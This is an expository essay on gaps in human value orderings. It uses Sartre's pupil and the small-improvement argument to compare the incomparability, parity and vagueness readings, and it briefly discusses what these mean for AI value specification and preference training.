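# Incomparability, Parity and Vagueness: Three Readings of the Gaps in Human Value Orderings

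## Gaps in a value ordering

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and how goods compare. Philosophers in this field usually assume that two comparable options stand in one of three relations: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. But for some pairs, neither option seems better and the two do not seem equally good. Such a pair is a gap, and philosophers disagree about what a gap is.

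In the standard example, from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), a pupil in occupied France came to Sartre for advice. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father leaned towards collaboration. His mother lived alone with him and had no other comfort. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay and help her to live. Anything he did for his mother would certainly do her good. Fighting served a far larger end but might achieve nothing, because he could be held in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

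Sartre considered where the pupil might look for an answer. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour, but his mother and his countrymen both have a claim to that love. Kant's ethics forbids him to treat a person as a means, yet he risks treating the fighters that way if he stays and his mother that way if he goes. His feelings cannot decide it either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

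Sartre meant the case to illustrate a world without God and without values fixed in advance, but the example does not depend on that doctrine or on the pupil's uncertainty about the journey. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the pupil could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. The choice still looks hard. Wang concludes that the difficulty lies in how the two goods weigh against each other, and that more facts would not remove it.

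### Orderings, ties and completions

An ordering of options is a relation, "at least as good as", that holds between some or all pairs of them. A is better than B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

Two conditions make an ordering behave like the ordering of numbers by size. Transitivity requires that whenever A is at least as good as B, it is also at least as good as every option C that B equals or beats. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. An ordering can be transitive without being complete. For example, "at least as tall and at least as heavy as" is transitive, but it does not rank a tall, light man against a short, heavy one.

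Transitivity distinguishes a tie from a gap. If A and B are equally good, then anything better than A is also better than B. So if staying and leaving were equally good, adding a warm coat for the journey should make leaving the better choice. Few people would say that a coat settles the matter for Sartre's pupil, and the philosopher Joseph Raz turned this observation into a test for gaps.

Options that offer different kinds of good do not always form a gap. Wang gives the example of two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between the bundles, while a second prefers neither and yet is not indifferent. Both shoppers face the same bundles, but only the second has incomplete preferences.

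A completion of an ordering is a ranking that fills every gap and keeps every original comparison. Suppose that leaving by a safe route is better than leaving by a dangerous one, and that the ordering has a gap between staying and each of these options. Every completion ranks the safe route above the dangerous one, but completions differ on where they rank staying.

### Better in what respect

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) holds that one thing is better than another only in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Similarly, one stick is greater than another only in some respect, such as length or mass. The covering consideration need not be a single deep value. "Goodness as a career" may be just a list: the salary, the interest of the work, the colleagues, and the time left for a family.

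For Sartre's pupil, the covering consideration is something like how good an option is as a thing for him to do, which includes both the national cause and his mother's care. The gap can close under a different consideration. For example, staying is plainly better as a way of caring for his mother.

Some philosophers think that values can be ranked in the abstract, without a substantive covering consideration, so that human life matters more than the pleasure of a good meal. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, replies with the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on fine dinners. It is hard to believe that this doctor has misjudged the value of life. The relevant consideration is a whole way of living, within which a dinner can sometimes come first.

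Covering considerations also explain why some failures of comparison are of no interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. Neither has a taste, so tastiness does not apply to them. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable. They are not gaps, and nobody has to choose between them on that basis. The pupil's two options, by contrast, both bear on the cause and on his mother.

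### Three readings

On the incomparability reading, neither option is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparative relation holds between them. On the parity reading, which is Chang's, neither option is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable because a fourth relation, parity, holds between them. On the vagueness reading, whose best-known defender is the philosopher John Broome, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other.

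Defenders of incomparability and of parity say it is false that leaving is better than staying, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. Defenders of vagueness say that in a gap none of these three claims is determinately true, and at least some are neither true nor false. The views also differ over what Chang calls the trichotomy thesis, the claim that any two comparable things must be related by better, worse or equally good. Parity requires the thesis to be false. Incomparability and vagueness are both compatible with it, and according to Chang their defenders mostly take it for granted.

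According to a deflationary position that Chang associates with Donald Regan, one of the three ordinary relations holds in every such case, but people often cannot tell which. On this view, the options facing Sartre's pupil are ranked even though he cannot tell how. Wang describes this as a minority position, but it deserves a reply. Anyone who argues that the gaps are real has to explain why ignorance is not enough to account for them.

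### The word "incommensurable"

Most of the literature on gaps uses the word "incommensurability", which misleads newcomers because authors use it for different things. The word began in Greek geometry, with the discovery that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written in whole numbers. Chang (2013) counts six uses in the philosophy of value alone. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, for instance, applied the word to values that people cannot fully realise together, such as justice and mercy.

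Chang reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit of measurement. Such values can still be clearly ranked, since one can know that oatmeal is the better breakfast without being able to say by how much. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, two things are incommensurable when it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. That definition covers parity and incomparability but not vagueness. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, extend the term to all three readings.

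These differences can make a substantive thesis contradictory. Broome's chapter in the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited is titled "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness". That is a contradiction in terms in the Encyclopedia's vocabulary but a substantive claim in Broome's, because he calls two things incommensurate when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good. Using the word "gap" does not commit a writer to any of these definitions.

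### The example in numbers

As a simple model, suppose that each of the pupil's options has a score on two goods, the national cause first and care for his mother second. Leaving (L) scores (7, 3) and staying (S) scores (3, 7). In Broome's version of the story, some routes to Britain are safer than others, and a safer route makes it more likely both that the pupil will fight and that his mother will see him again. So leaving by the safer route (L+) scores (7.2, 3.2).

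Let the cause have weight w and care the remaining weight, 1 − w. The overall values are then:

- L = 7w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 4w
- L+ = 7.2w + 3.2(1 − w) = 3.2 + 4w
- S = 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w

Suppose finally that nothing fixes w more closely than somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Four weights from that range give these results:

| w | L | L+ | S | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.60 | 4.80 | 5.40 | S, L+, L |
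| 0.48 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 5.08 | L+, S, L |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.20 | 5.00 | L+, then L and S tied |
| 0.60 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 4.60 | L+, L, S |

L+ beats L by 0.2 whatever the weight. L beats S only if 3 + 4w is greater than 7 − 4w, so w must exceed 0.5. L+ beats S only if w exceeds 0.475. Both thresholds lie inside the range, so S forms a gap with both L and L+. L and S tie only at w = 0.5, and improving L to L+ breaks that tie without closing the gap.

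The gap has limits. Broome imagines a range of versions of leaving, from an easy crossing and a large contribution by the pupil, which is definitely better than staying, to a dangerous journey that will probably fail, which is definitely worse. The model has similar limits. If we add k to both of L's scores, leaving beats staying at every weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 when k is above 0.8, and loses at every weight in that range when k is below −0.8. Between those two values of k, the answer depends on w.

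The numbers are only an illustration, since no real case would have a range that ends exactly at 0.4 and 0.6. They fit the vagueness reading most easily, with each value of w as a sharpening, or one admissible way of making "better" precise. A defender of parity can accept them as a rough picture of a relation that does not itself consist in weights. But someone who thinks the two options cannot be compared at all may reject the whole model, because scoring a war effort and a mother's care on one scale and adding the scores already compares them.

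### Why the question arises for AI

The gap disappears if w is fixed at any one value. A system that maximises a single score removes the gap automatically, because for any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. Wang's example is a self-driving car's planning software, which combines safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use into one weighted sum and picks the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights express a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

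Human values may not fit such a score. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, starts from Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It concludes that no consistent utility function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number, can represent those values completely. But outcomes can lack a common unit and still have a complete ranking, as the two breakfasts do. The argument works only if some outcomes really form gaps, so it depends on how one interprets those gaps.

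The same issue comes up when developers train language models on human judgments. An annotator picks one of two answers, and a second model learns to predict the picks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the annotator cannot say that the answers are incomparable. Because she must choose, she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the system will treat the reversal as irrational.

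This worry has some experimental support. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) studied choices between monetary gambles and found that about 40 per cent of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, though they did so infrequently. There were more inconsistencies and reversals when subjects were forced to choose. But gambles for money are very different from the pupil's dilemma, and a gap in someone's preferences need not be a gap in what is good.

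Benavoli and colleagues describe a standard model of noisy choice in which a person picks each of two options half the time if and only if the options have equal scores. Suppose that annotators in the numerical example are forced to choose between L and S, and they split evenly. A system that fits this model to their answers will record a tie, so it must rank L+ above S, which the annotators may not accept.

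## The small-improvement argument

The observation about the warm coat is an instance of the small-improvement argument, which Andersson and Herlitz describe as the most influential argument for the existence of gaps. It concerns two options, A and B, and a slightly better version of A, written A+. It has three premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
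3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. Given premise 1, none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

For Sartre's pupil, A is leaving (L), A+ is leaving by the safer route (L+), and B is staying (S). Premise 2 is secure because L+ scores higher than L on both goods. Premises 1 and 3 are judgments about the case.

To prove the last step, suppose that L and S were equally good. Then L would be at least as good as S, and since L+ is at least as good as L, L+ would be at least as good as S by transitivity. S could not also be at least as good as L+, because then L would be at least as good as L+, which contradicts premise 2. So L+ would be better than S. This contradicts premise 3, so L and S are not equally good.

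The proof does not depend on the size of the improvement. A small one just makes premise 3 easier to believe.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) point out in *Small amendment arguments* that the change need not be an improvement either. Suppose that a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between Dylan's first and second concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because of a particular song he sang that night. The first concert and the opera are therefore not exactly equal for her, since otherwise the second concert and the opera would be equal too. The argument also works with a slightly worse version of an option.

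Raz wrote that "the test of incommensurability is failure of transitivity", which makes the argument sound more paradoxical than it is. The non-transitive relation is "neither better nor worse than". L is neither better nor worse than S, and S is neither better nor worse than L+, yet L+ is better than L. "At least as good as" can still be transitive, as "at least as tall and at least as heavy as" is.

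### From Savage to Chang

The argument began as a point about preferences. Andersson and Herlitz trace it to work on decision theory by Leonard Savage in 1954 and Duncan Luce in 1958. In 1974, Ronald de Sousa illustrated it with an example that Raleigh quotes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. A woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the usual axioms she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue by the same margin, but she does not. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable.

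In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz turned the idea into a test for valuable options, the "mark of incommensurability". Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Raz considered any pair that passes this test incomparable.

Two years earlier, Derek Parfit had reached a different view from puzzles about the value of populations. He held that a certain novelist may be neither better nor worse than a certain poet, and not exactly as good, while the two remain roughly comparable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the small-improvement argument in work on moral dilemmas, where the dreadfulness of a choice does not by itself prove a gap. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, but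 the two outcomes might be equally bad.

Chang asks the reader to imagine a legal career and a philosophical career, neither better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it does not seem to follow that law is now the better choice. This is only the first stage of Chang's case for parity. She needs a second argument to show that the two careers are still comparable, and a third to show that they are not merely a borderline case.

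Raz, Parfit and Chang accept much the same argument but draw three different conclusions from it. The argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", but it does not establish which of these conclusions is right. A pair in which even a large improvement to one item did not make it better than the other might be stronger evidence for incomparability. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has examined such a "huge-improvement argument", but thinks there seems to be a way around it too.

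### Giving up transitivity instead

The proof relies on transitivity, which is hard to avoid. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, offered a version that seems to do without it. They assume that A equals B, replace B with A in premise 3, and get the contradiction that A+ is not better than A. Raleigh objects that "equals" here means "is equally good as", not "is the same thing as". We can swap equally good things in comparisons only if we already accept a principle that implies the transitivity in question.

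Raleigh also shows that one can run the argument backwards. If the ordering is complete and the three premises hold, L and S must be equally good, since neither is better. But L+ is better than L and not better than S, which violates transitivity. The premises, transitivity and completeness therefore cannot all be true, but we cannot determine from the argument alone which to reject.

Van Hees and colleagues describe the ranking held by someone who keeps completeness, in which L and S are equally good, S and L+ are equally good, and L+ is better than L. This ranking contains no circle in which each option is better than the next. It even allows for a best choice, since L+ and S are each at least as good as every other option. But a person who ranks things this way could swap L+ for S, swap S for L, and then pay to get L+ back, ending up with the original option and less money. To exclude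 such circles, van Hees and colleagues consider a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids any circle of "at least as good" that includes a strict "better". Any ranking that meets this condition must leave a gap somewhere among the three options, but the gap need not be between L and S. Those two could be equally good, with the gap between L+ and S.

Raleigh thinks the main question is whether transitivity is really the safer assumption, and lists reasons for doubt. Some philosophers hold that an option has value only relative to the alternative it is compared with. Others construct long series of options in which each step seems acceptable but the series as a whole does not. Raleigh still has a weak intuition in favour of transitivity.

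When the subject is goodness rather than preference, there is a further reason to keep the principle that anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. If L and S are "equally good" but an improved L is no better than S, then "equally good" no longer means that one can be substituted for the other in comparisons, and little remains of the idea of a tie. A defender of completeness who drops the principle can call L and S equally good, but the pair still behaves like a gap in the ordering.

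Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a separate complaint, that the argument's two main premises conflict. Carlson (2011), in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, replied that changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

### Premises that may be indeterminate

A valid argument supports its conclusion only if its premises are true, and in a gap they may be neither true nor false. In the numerical example, Premise 1 requires that neither L nor S is better, which holds only at w = 0.5. Premise 3 requires that L+ is not better than S, which holds only when w is 0.475 or less. No weight satisfies both, so if every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better", the premises are never true together. The conclusion is false at every weight, because L is always better than S, worse than S or equal to it.

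A weaker argument still works. Neither L nor S is determinately better than the other, and L+ is determinately better than L but not determinately better than S. So L and S are not determinately equal, because if they tied at every weight, L+ would beat S at every weight. This is weaker than the original conclusion because it leaves equality possible, and in the example L and S do tie at one weight. Someone who accepts only the weaker premises can say that one of the three ordinary relations holds but that it is indeterminate which.

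In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from an indeterminacy that comes from the vagueness of "better", "worse" and "equally good". Andersson and Herlitz read Ryan Wasserman, Justin Klocksiem and Gustafsson as all drawing the conservative moral that, if vagueness leaves the argument's conclusion in doubt, we should not rely on that conclusion to add new relations to our account of value.

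Gustafsson nevertheless rejects Espinoza's way of making the point. On Gustafsson's reading, Espinoza holds that the mere possibility of indeterminacy is enough to defeat the argument. Gustafsson's own objection is that some of the argument's comparisons might be indeterminate. The difference affects how much a critic has to show, because the vagueness of "better" does not by itself make L+ and S a borderline pair, just as the vagueness of "bald" does not make every man a borderline case of baldness.

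A defender of the argument must show that L+ is not better than S, as premise 3 requires, and not merely that it is unclear whether L+ is better. People's impression that L+ does not seem better fits both claims equally well. Anyone who explains the gap by vagueness must in turn explain why premises 1 and 3 seem true together if no sharpening makes them both true.

### Premises that we may not know

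Regan's explanation uses neither new relations nor indeterminacy. According to Raleigh, Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting all three premises, and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. On this view, people mistake "I cannot see that L+ is better than S" for "L+ is not better than S".

The numerical example makes this a serious possibility. Suppose that w has one correct value, and that the pupil knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in between equally likely. The chance that L is better than S is 50 per cent, and the chance that L+ is better is 62.5 per cent. Leaving and staying would have a definite ranking, but he would still be far from knowing that the safer route makes leaving the better choice.

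However, this kind of ignorance should affect what the pupil does. Averaged over the possible weights, L and S are each worth 5 and L+ is worth 5.2, so a pupil who was merely ignorant would have a reason to lean towards leaving once the safer route was available. To many people, the improvement seems to give him no such reason. A follower of Regan could reply that nobody has exact probabilities for how much a war effort weighs against a mother's care, so there is no average to take. That reply is reasonable, but it only moves the gap from the pupil's values to his probabilities.

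Ignorance can also explain some hard cases and vagueness the others. *How It All Relates*, a study of value relations from Lund University, argues that in some hard comparisons one of the ordinary relations determinately holds but we don't know which, while in others it is indeterminate which one holds. On this view, no hard case involves incomparability or parity.

### How people judge small improvements

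Philosophers had mostly relied on their own reactions to these cases until Messerli and Reuter presented the cases to members of the public, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and 97 others compared careers at two similar law firms. Each could answer that the first was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then compared the same careers again, with two extra holidays added to the first.

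Of the people who had no preference between the two law firms, 78 (85 per cent) preferred the job that was improved with extra holidays. Of the 42 who had answered "neither" about law and art, 33 still did after the improvement. A second study offered a choice between going out with friends and doing sports, then added one dollar to one option. Of the 41 people who had no initial preference, 60 per cent still had none with the dollar added. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 per cent of those with no initial preference chose the option with the dollar.

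So ordinary people treat ties and hard comparisons differently, as premise 3 requires. But most participants did not find the supposedly hard comparisons hard. In the career study, 57 of the 99 thought one career was better than the other.

A third question tested premise 2 by asking whether a lawyer's career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them. Of the 33 people who had answered "neither" twice, 20 said it was, so 20 of the 99 people accepted every premise of the argument. Messerli and Reuter describe these 20 as violating transitivity and wonder whether they are irrational. But the principle these people violate is what Messerli and Reuter call negative transitivity: if A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then A+ is not better than A. Any ordering with this kind of gap violates negative transitivity but is still transitive in the usual sense,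 so the 20 need not have made a mistake.

The other 13 are more puzzling, since they denied that extra holidays make a job better. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, investigated this with new cases. Participants named their own pair of drinks, events, university courses or countries to live in, picking two that they could not rank as better or worse. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones.

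| Choice | Improvement | Still "neither" after the improvement | Of these, preferred A+ to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | Two extra holidays | 33 of 42 | 20 of 33 |
| Friends or sports | One dollar | 60% of 41 | 71% |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% | 6 of 21 |
| Two events | 5% discount | 37% | 3 of 14 |
| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 51% | 17 of 29 |
| A country for one year | One dollar a week | 39 of 83 | 13 of 39 |
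| A country for 25 years | One dollar a week | 42 of 78 | 22 of 42 |

For drinks and events, most people who were unmoved by the discount also denied that a discounted drink or ticket was better than the same thing at full price. More people accepted premise 2 when the choice was important, though the difference between one year and 25 years abroad was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). The groups were small, and the order of the questions had a large effect. Among 103 new participants who answered only the third question, between 85 and 91 per cent preferred the discounted option.

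Reuter and Messerli explain the pattern with an idea from the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh. People often sort options into coarse grades, as a teacher sorts essays into As and Bs, and a small discount does not lift a drink into a higher grade. Once people ignore the discount in one comparison, they keep ignoring it in the next. If that is right, some of these answers come from people who put tea, discounted tea and coffee in the same grade and treat all three as equally good, so those answers do not reveal gaps.

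### Can the experiments separate the readings?

Messerli and Reuter thought their results refuted Regan and counted against incomparability. Against Regan, they argued that if two options were merely too close to call, a small incentive should have made the difference visible. This argument works only if the incentive is large enough to outweigh people's ignorance. In the numerical example, the pupil knows so little about w that the move from L to L+ doesn't settle the comparison. Two extra holidays are a very small part of a career, so they may not settle it either.

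Messerli and Reuter tested incomparability with a new sample of 155 people, of whom 71 judged that a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an architect. Those 71 said how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, it would take for them to choose one of the two, and rated how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers are incomparable, people who choose one once holidays are added must be choosing it for the holidays, so those who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. Participants asked for about nine on average, and the number had almost no correlation with the importance of holidays (r = −0.07, p = 0.586). They concluded that people were comparing the careers, and that rough equality or parity fits the data better than incomparability.

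The conclusion is too strong, because the failed prediction is not unique to incomparability. On the numerical model, leaving is better than staying at every weight once the improvement is large enough, and someone who benefits more from each extra holiday should need fewer holidays to reach that point. Defenders of parity and of vagueness have the same reason to expect this negative correlation. Its absence may only show that people used their own scales to answer the two questions.

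The studies also did not offer participants answers that would separate the readings. "Neither better nor worse" covers equality, incomparability and parity, and people who thought the matter unclear or did not know had no other option. A more useful questionnaire would let people distinguish "it is false that the improved career is better" from "it is unclear whether it is better" and from "one of them is better, but I cannot tell which". Even then, participants would be reporting how they understand their own judgments, and they could be wrong about that.

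Reuter and Messerli also asked about tossing a coin. The philosopher Peter Schaber had claimed that people would readily toss a coin between equal options but would think it inappropriate in a hard case, and Chang had argued that a coin toss cannot properly settle a hard case. In a study of 146 people, those who found their choice hard accepted a coin toss about as often as those for whom a discount had settled it: 52 and 64 per cent for drinks, 79 and 75 per cent for events, and 52 and 56 per cent for courses. None of these differences was statistically significant. The importance of the choice mattered more, as about 75 per cent accepted a coin toss for a year abroad, against 50 per cent for 25 years. The similar rates for hard and settled choices are evidence against Schaber's claim about what people think. Reuter and Messerli accept that a survey cannot refute Chang's claim, which is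 about what is appropriate.

Economists have since designed experiments in which subjects reveal gaps through their behaviour. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), subjects can express indifference by picking several items from a menu. One group must always choose, while the other can express indecision by avoiding or delaying the choice at a small expected cost. This improves on a single "neither" box because it uses behaviour to distinguish ties from gaps.

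In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) looked for patterns in choices under uncertainty that no plausible complete ranking could produce, and found many. They traced people's deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging between outcomes, and an inability to rank the options. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that completeness is neither a convincing requirement of rationality nor a plausible description of people, and builds a theory of decision-making without it.

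These results make it harder to dismiss gaps in preference as noise or ties. They do not support one reading over another, because someone who finds two options incomparable, on a par or too unclear to rank may have the same reason to put off the choice or leave it to chance.

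## Incomparability as the absence of any comparison

Raz's explanation of the gaps is the simplest of the three. Once the pupil has listed everything that matters about leaving and about staying, there is no further fact about how the two options rank, so more thought will not reveal one. Raz distinguished incomparability sharply from indifference. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) quotes him as writing that incomparability reflects "the inability of reason to guide our action" and does not make the choice unimportant.

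Some comparative statements are true of incomparable options. One is "Staying is not better than leaving", which Chang counts as negative because it describes a way the world is not. Incomparable options lack only positive relations, and only with each other. Both could still be better than a third option, such as collaborating with the occupiers. Raz also distinguished incomparability from vagueness, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributed to the general indeterminacy of language.

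The small-improvement argument supports this reading only if there is no fourth relation. Raz and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also argued for incomparability from the nature of goods such as friendship and marriage.

### Goods that are not for sale

Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant and refuse. Yet many people take better-paid jobs far from those they love without causing outrage. Raz argues that work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people may strike their own balance between them. Taking cash for one's absence puts the companionship itself up for sale, so refusing has a symbolic meaning.

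Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the next step as an argument by elimination. The refusal expresses a high regard for the relationship, so it must rest on some belief about how companionship compares with money. It cannot rest on the belief that companionship is worse, or that the two are equally good. Nor can it rest on the belief that companionship is better, because anyone who held that belief should be glad to buy a friend at a good price, and people refuse that trade too. The only belief left is that the two are incomparable. Raz concludes that holding this belief is part of being a friend or a spouse, which is why philosophers call the view constitutive incomparability. In his view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends are "simply incapable of having friends" rather than mistaken.

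Chang finds it hard to believe that being a friend requires thinking friendship incomparable with money. Someone who thinks that a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing in it cannot express a higher regard for one side. A person may think chocolate mousse incomparable with cheese and crackers without revering either. Chang suspects that the argument is appealing because people also use "incomparable" figuratively to mean far better than the rest, as in "an incomparable performance".

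An ordinary ranking can also explain the refusals. A person who ranks avoiding a cash exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third would neither sell a friend nor buy one. Raz saw this possibility but denied that it matches how people value these things. Chang answers with the example of a lonely yacht owner who can ask God to exchange his yacht for a shared history with a friend, and who would do well to make the trade.

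Chang proposes that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning that it is better and no increase in the sum would change that. This does not hold for every friendship. Chang thinks a slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher is worth having, but not worth more than a million dollars' worth of goods. If the proposal is right, the spouse and the money are not a gap in the ordering, because the spouse is better however large the sum.

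Experimental evidence also supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 study in which Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas had people choose between commodities, money and things that lose some of their value when traded, such as friendship. Participants tended to choose the third kind and found the choice easiest when the alternative was money, so they did not hesitate over these pairs as Sartre's pupil did. Beattie and Barlas think that people follow a rule here rather than calculate.

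### Anderson's three conditions

Anderson's account covers more ordinary cases. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), as Andersson and Herlitz report, she held that two goods are incomparable on some scale when:

1. they meet the standards of the scale in very different ways;
2. neither is a grossly better example of its own way than the other is of its own;
3. neither way of meeting the standards is categorically superior.

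The case of Sartre's pupil fits these conditions well. Fighting and caring are worthwhile in very different ways, neither is a trivial instance of its kind, and neither kind of claim always comes first. The case of the spouse and the money fits less well, because the third condition fails if companionship is a higher kind of good than money.

Anderson explains why comparison fails under these conditions with a pragmatic theory of value, on which calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it. If a comparison would serve no practical purpose, it is neither true nor false, and the goods are incomparable. A comparison can lack a purpose in three ways. It can be pointless, like a complete ranking of the world's art. The choice can be one that should be left to whim, such as how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Or the goods can play such different roles that weighing them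 against each other makes no sense. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson says, you would ask what you owe to your mother and your friend, not which has more value.

Chang replies that almost any comparison can acquire a purpose. The judge of a youth art contest may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concert and funding the display of a Picasso. Someone free to choose a dessert on a whim may still have good reason to compare the nutritional content of the cake and the mousse. Chang thinks Anderson has shown only that the mother and the friend share no unit of value and that one should not try to maximise them, neither of which rules out ranking them.

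Both arguments infer a claim about value from how decent people behave, and that inference is weak. A parent who refuses to say which of two children is more gifted may still know the answer. To get from "one should not compare" to "no comparison holds", Anderson needs her pragmatism, and Raz needs the idea that such truths depend on taking part in a social practice, so that friendship and money may be incomparable for one person and comparable for another. Readers who accept neither premise should conclude only that some comparisons are inappropriate.

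The argument about indignation would not help with Sartre's pupil either, because the idea of weighing his mother against his country did not offend him. He went to Sartre because he wanted to weigh them and could not. For cases like his, the argument for incomparability still depends on there being no fourth relation.

### Choosing without a ranking

Even if leaving and staying are incomparable, the pupil must do one or the other. Raz argues that reasons determine which options are eligible, and the will then settles on one. The economist Amartya Sen supplied a precise rule for eligibility. The usual theory of rational choice requires an optimal option, one at least as good as every alternative. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that a maximal option is enough, one that no alternative beats.

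Andersson and Herlitz illustrate the difference with three pieces of fruit. The pear is better than the orange, and the apple is incomparable with both.

- The apple is not optimal, because it is not at least as good as the pear or the orange. It is maximal, because neither is better than it.
- The pear is not optimal, because it is not at least as good as the apple. It is maximal, because neither the apple nor the orange is better.
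- The orange is neither, because the pear is better.

The usual theory therefore permits nothing, while Sen's rule permits the apple or the pear and forbids the orange. The pupil's options have the same structure, with staying corresponding to the apple, leaving by the safer route to the pear, and leaving by the dangerous route to the orange. He may stay or go, but if he goes he should take the safer route.

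A finite set of options always contains a maximal one, as long as betterness never runs in a circle. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, because that would complete a circle. Since the set is finite, you eventually reach an option that no other is better than. But which options are maximal depends on what is available. Without the pear, the orange becomes maximal too, and this causes problems when choices come one after another.

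Sen's motive was partly practical. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) observed that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. His later lecture describes Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two outcomes, though he can rank each of them above the destruction of all Iraq. Sen calls incompleteness "assertive" when it survives full reflection, and "tentative" when more information or thought might remove it. The rule applies to both kinds. Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks, should have eaten either one, because even if one was better, it could not tell which.

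### Whether "not worse" is enough

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, Chang argues that a choice needs more support than this. Suppose you are judging a piano competition and must give first prize for musical talent to Anastice or Beatrice. If their talents are incomparable, Sen's rule lets you choose Anastice. When Beatrice demands a justification, you can say that nobody better than Anastice entered, but the same is true of Beatrice. If you mention Anastice's delightful phrasing, you are judging only one part of talent, not the whole.

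Chang claims more generally that a reason justifies a choice only in virtue of some comparison between the alternatives, a view she calls comparativism. The fact that dinner out would be fun does not justify going if the dinner would be mildly amusing and marking papers at home would be hilarious. Chang says that eligibility, too, can justify a choice only if the chosen option is at least as eligible as the others, which is itself a comparison.

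The dinner example does not count against Sen, because staying at home is the better option in it and his rule therefore forbids the dinner too. The example supports the claim that a justification fails when something better is available, and a defender of maximality agrees with that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hsieh has argued that comparativists have no reason to reject maximality. Sen adds that we cannot insist on a complete ranking just because it would help people decide, since whether they need one is the point in dispute.

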